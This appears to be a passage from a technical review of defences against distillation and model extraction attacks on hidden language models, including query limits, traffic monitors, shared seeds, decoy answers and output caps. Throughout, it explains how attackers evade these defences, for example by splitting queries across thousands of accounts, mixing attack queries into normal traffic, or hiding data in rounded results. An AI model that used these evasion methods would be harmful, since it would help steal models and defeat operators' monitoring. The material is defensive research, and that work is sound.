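The comparison works better when the secret is the training data, but even then the usual guarantee, that an attacker can't tell whether a record was in that data, can be the wrong one. Liu and colleagues show that it is neither sufficient nor necessary to stop a model from reproducing protected text. If a famous passage appears in thousands of documents, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so the model may reproduce the passage without revealing whether that document was included. Conversely, training on a rare email may make the model hundreds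 of times more likely to produce it, which is strong evidence that the email was included, even though the model remains very unlikely to produce it. They propose instead measuring how many queries an attacker would need, on average, to make the model produce any protected passage of a given length.

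## Limits, monitoring and noise for queries to a hidden model

Much like the operator of a statistical server, the owner of a hidden model can restrict queries, watch for suspicious ones, or perturb the answers. Researchers have tried versions of all three on language models, mostly to prevent distillation, in which someone copies a model by training a new one on its answers.

### Fewer scores and fewer kinds of query

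If an API stops returning log-probabilities and shows users only the chosen token, the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models needs nearly 15 times as many queries. Finding a width of 4,096 would then take about 62 million queries. A company could still afford this, since finding a model's width originally cost at most $800.

Returning fewer scores protects the model less. When Nie and colleagues cut the number of relative scores in each answer from 100 to 5, the average uncertainty about the full distribution rose only from 0.809 to 0.984. The effect on copying also depended on the skill. In programming, unlike in mathematics, the top scores transferred about as much of the original's improvement as all the logits did (46% and 44%), and written programs transferred all of it. For mathematics, 2,000 written solutions were enough to copy the skill.

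Nie and colleagues did not test rounding. Rounding removes information from each answer, but a user who can shift a score by a known amount can recover the lost digits. Suppose a score is 0.537 and the API rounds it to one decimal place, giving 0.5. The user adds 0.01 to the score and still sees 0.5, then adds 0.02 instead and sees 0.6. The score must therefore be between 0.53 and 0.54. Rounding works better if users cannot make such small adjustments through the API.

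Anthropic has restricted a different kind of output, the reasoning that its Claude models write before they answer. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that copiers then extracted 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives a similar reduction in harvested data, around 90% to 99%, based on early evidence. This is the best evidence from a working service that restricting outputs can help. However, it measures how much data the copiers collected, and a copier may need only a small part of what it used to collect. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check how a model reached its answer.

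### Comparing a window of traffic with normal use

A single query from a copier often looks ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compare a whole window of 1,500 queries with past queries from honest users. Their program converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings have similar lists. It then calculates

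average similarity among honest queries + average similarity among new queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If the three averages are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.32, the result is 0.06. Two windows of honest queries should give a result near zero. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest windows with each other, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

The researchers tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, from four kinds of extraction attack:

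| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Attack queries are hard to detect when they make up a small share of a window, because the expected signal is proportional to the square of that share. A window with 5% attack queries gives 1/400 of the signal of a window with only attack queries. Larger windows help by reducing random variation. In a test on five of the pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of the 5% attacks with windows of 1,500 queries, but 1.2% with windows of 100.

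The false-alarm rate is low, but a service that receives ten million queries a day, or about 6,700 windows, would still have to investigate about 20 false alarms daily. One rival method caught more of the most diluted attacks (70.5%), but it flagged 14.2% of honest windows, which would mean more than 900 false alarms a day at that volume.

Attackers can adapt to the detector by choosing queries that resemble normal traffic. In one test, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of traffic, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. A patient attacker might instead get its queries into the sample of supposedly honest traffic. When 5% of that sample came from an attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows but only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack.

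Liu and colleagues tested the detector on stored queries, not on a live commercial service. They also left out long conversations, queries that use tools, and information about accounts and timing. Normal use changes over time, so an operator would have to keep updating the honest sample without letting attack queries into it.

No monitor of this kind can detect a copier whose queries look exactly like honest ones. The probability of an alarm under attack can exceed its probability under normal use by at most the distance between the two distributions of traffic. If that distance is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3%, the monitor will detect at most 10.3% of attacks. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that most existing defences assume that attackers' queries differ from normal ones.

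Ari Karchmer proved a related limit in 2023. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient monitor that only watches queries and leaves honest users alone is guaranteed to stop someone from extracting a model that works like a small decision tree. Language models are far more complicated, so we can't infer from the theorem how easily someone could copy one unnoticed.

### Copying through thousands of accounts

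Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three large copying campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, fewer than half the queries in one of the detector's windows.

A later campaign was spread even more thinly over time. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes Anthropic's complaint to two US senators that people linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fake accounts for over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, easily within the range of an ordinary user.

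Low volume alone would not hide such an account from Liu and colleagues' detector, which reliably caught attacks in windows of 100 queries if at least half the queries came from the attacker. But copiers can lower that share by mixing their queries with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic found one proxy network that did this and controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic connected the accounts using evidence that a monitor of query text would not have. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and the metadata for Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

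The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that copiers also harvested users' exchanges with Claude. If ordinary users wrote those queries for their own purposes, even a perfect query monitor would not flag them.

A copier can evade a limit on each account by spreading queries over many accounts, and the same weakness affects a database that keeps a separate query history for each user. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues used a measure of privacy loss to estimate how much information each account had obtained. The user's computer had to solve a puzzle before it could read each answer, and the puzzles were harder for accounts that had obtained more. This leaves the answers unchanged, but a copier with thousands of accounts could keep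 the estimate for each one low.

Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because copiers had most often exploited those routes. Honest researchers therefore face extra checks meant to detect fraudulent accounts.

### Giving different accounts the same random choices

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a copier can ask similar questions many times and learn from the variety of the answers. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, make the random choices repeat across accounts:

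1. The server sorts possible queries into groups with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many times each account has asked something in each group.
3. It uses the group and the count to choose the seed, a number that determines the random choices.

When two accounts each ask their first question about fractions, both questions get the same seed. Their second questions share a different seed. Identical questions with the same seed get identical answers. Within one account, each question in a group gets a new seed, so the user sees the normal range of answers.

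This resembles the sticky noise in TableBuilder. Suppose 50 accounts each ask the same question 100 times. The copier gets 5,000 answers, but only 100 independent draws. If the sampling error falls with the square root of the number of independent draws, it is about seven times (√50) as large as it would be with 5,000.

Diao and colleagues trained copies on a large model's answers to ten versions of each question. In the protected case, similar questions shared a seed with probability 0.7, to imitate mistakes in the grouping. The table shows the copies' scores on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval):

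| Test and copying model | Before copying | Normal answers | Shared random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH, Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence removed 19% to 44% of the improvement the copies would have gained without it. It was much weaker in a test on image models, where a standard measure of image error rose only from 8.5 to 9.2 with the same imperfect grouping and partly shared randomness. The error reached 29.8 when the grouping was perfect and all the randomness was shared.

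A copier could get around the defence by sending similar questions through one account, or by rewording them so that they fall into different groups. Both require some knowledge of the secret grouping. The defence is also less effective if the copier asks about many subjects, because fewer of the answers share their random choices. It has no effect on a model that always returns its most likely token.

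Someone with a single account loses nothing, but Diao and colleagues acknowledge that academic evaluators who use many accounts would see less variety. They recommend giving these evaluators separate access without shared seeds. Similarly, two independent research teams that asked the same questions in the same order would get the same answers, and might mistake this for a successful replication.

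### Decoy answers

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) tried to waste a copier's queries on useless facts. For each subject, they prepared 1,500 questions with true answers that would not help a copy on the target tests. In medicine, these covered obsolete ideas such as the theory of the four humours.

The system scores how suspicious each query is from its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of earlier queries in the session. Once the score passes a threshold, the server adds a sentence to its normal answer that mentions one of the decoy topics. Some copying programs choose their next question from things mentioned in earlier answers, so they ask about the decoy. The answer to that question then mentions more decoys.

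Dai and Dong measured how often a copy gave the same answer as the original on five tests in medicine, finance and law. After 500 queries, agreement averaged 44.0% without a defence and 37.8% with the decoys. The system flagged none of 8,242 honest test questions. Adding errors to the answers reduced average agreement only to 42.6%. It also lowered accuracy for honest users by 2.1 percentage points and improved the copy on one finance test.

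The decoys worked mainly because the copier chose its questions predictably. They had almost no effect on copiers that used a fixed list of questions or imitated ordinary users. In medicine, the defence reduced agreement by 8.2 points when the copier used a single session, but by only 1.1 points when it divided its queries between 20 sessions. The 1.1-point reduction was smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment does not clearly show that the defence had any effect in the 20-session case.

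The zero false-alarm rate also warrants some caution because the honest queries were mostly isolated test questions. A researcher who sends hundreds of long, systematic questions in one session looks more like someone trying to copy the model. Dai and Dong tested heavy legitimate use and found that 95% of the scores were at most 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.6.

A wrongly flagged user of this system gets a true but irrelevant sentence, but other altered answers could do more harm. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, but the agencies report that copiers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A wrongly flagged researcher who assumed the answers were genuine might never notice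 the changes, and could publish false findings about the model.

### A study that needs 5,000 probe results

Suppose a company lets approved researchers send analysis code to a model they cannot download. One team wants to know where the model represents whether a statement is true. It trains probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations, for each of 20 kinds of statement at each of 50 layers, and runs each analysis five times with different random choices. This gives 5,000 results, each a probe's accuracy on 1,000 test statements.

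The experiments above tested ordinary queries to models, and none tested this kind of access. The comparison below therefore relies on arithmetic and on what happened with databases:

| Control | Attack it stops | Attack it misses | Effect on the study | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap of 1 megabyte per user | One user taking the weights | Theft of small secrets | None if summaries are enough | Arithmetic |
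| Shared ledger | Splitting an attack between users | Disguised repeats | One team can use up the allowance | Databases |
| Cached answers | Averaging exact repeats | Averaging near-repeats | May hide variation between runs | Databases |
| Rounding to whole percentages | Hiding data in later digits | Hiding data in the remaining digits | Hides very small differences | Arithmetic |
| Predictable refusals | Learning secrets from refusals | Combining permitted answers | More refusals, but known in advance | Databases |

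If each result is a 32-bit number, the whole study produces 20 kilobytes. A cap of one megabyte would let the team repeat it 50 times, leaving plenty of room for drafts and mistakes, and is still far below the 34 megabytes of a single 4,096 × 4,096 layer. Nobody has to understand the researchers' code to enforce the cap, but it has to cover everything that leaves the server, including error messages and running times. The cap also prevents researchers from downloading large sets of activations to look for unexpected patterns.

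Thirty-four colluding users could extract one layer if each used a full allowance. A shared ledger would prevent this by counting all their output together. The company should find it easier to link approved researchers than anonymous public API accounts, because the researchers' identities are verified. But counting output is much easier than deciding whether several analyses together reveal something secret. An auditor can easily compare sums, but no general method can tell whether two arbitrary programs compute the same thing. The ledger would also contain teams' unpublished ideas, so refusing one team's query because of another team's queries might reveal what the other team was studying.

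Cached answers matter only if the server adds random noise. Suppose the noise is typically 5 percentage points. Without a cache, a user could run the same code 100 times and average the results to reduce the noise to 0.5 points. A cache prevents this, but the user could get around it by replacing one of the 1,000 test statements each time. Each replacement changes the true accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but the server treats it as a new query and adds new noise. TableBuilder had a similar weakness. The cache could also harm the study if it ignored the random choices in the code, because the five repeats would then return the same number and make the results look more certain than they are.

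When accuracy is about 75%, a test on 1,000 statements has a typical sampling error of 1.4 points. Rounding to a whole percentage adds an error of only about 0.3 points, so it does little harm to a single result, but it can hide small differences, since 80.1% and 80.3% both become 80%. Each rounded result can still carry about 6.7 bits, so malicious code could hide a 1,000-character instruction in about 1,200 results. The server can make this harder by calculating the accuracies itself, although a user could still design probes whose accuracy depends on the secret.

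Random noise would do more damage to the research. Suppose the team compares two layers, with 100 results for each, and the true difference is 1 point. If the sampling errors are independent, the typical error in the comparison is 0.2 points, so the difference is easy to see. Adding noise of 5 points to each result raises that error to about 0.7 points, and the team could easily miss it. The cap already prevents theft of the whole model, so noise makes sense only for protecting some smaller secret.

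An automatic monitor could also flag legitimate research as copying. Anthropic describes repetitive queries concentrated on one narrow capability as a sign of copying, but a careful experiment often produces the same pattern. To avoid this mistake, a company would need to compare researchers' queries with those of other researchers, or check their code instead of their traffic.

Refusals can bias a study even if every result the server releases is exact. Suppose 4,500 probes have an average accuracy of 70% and the other 500 average 95%. If the server withholds the 500 best results because they look sensitive, the average falls from 72.5% to 70%, and the team may conclude that no layer represents truth especially well. A user who works out the rule can also learn from each refusal that the probe was very accurate.

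Simulatable auditing avoids this leak, because users can predict every refusal. For this study, the company could refuse any analysis of a named confidential data set, regardless of the probe's accuracy. The team would know before starting which analyses it could not run, and could list them with its findings.
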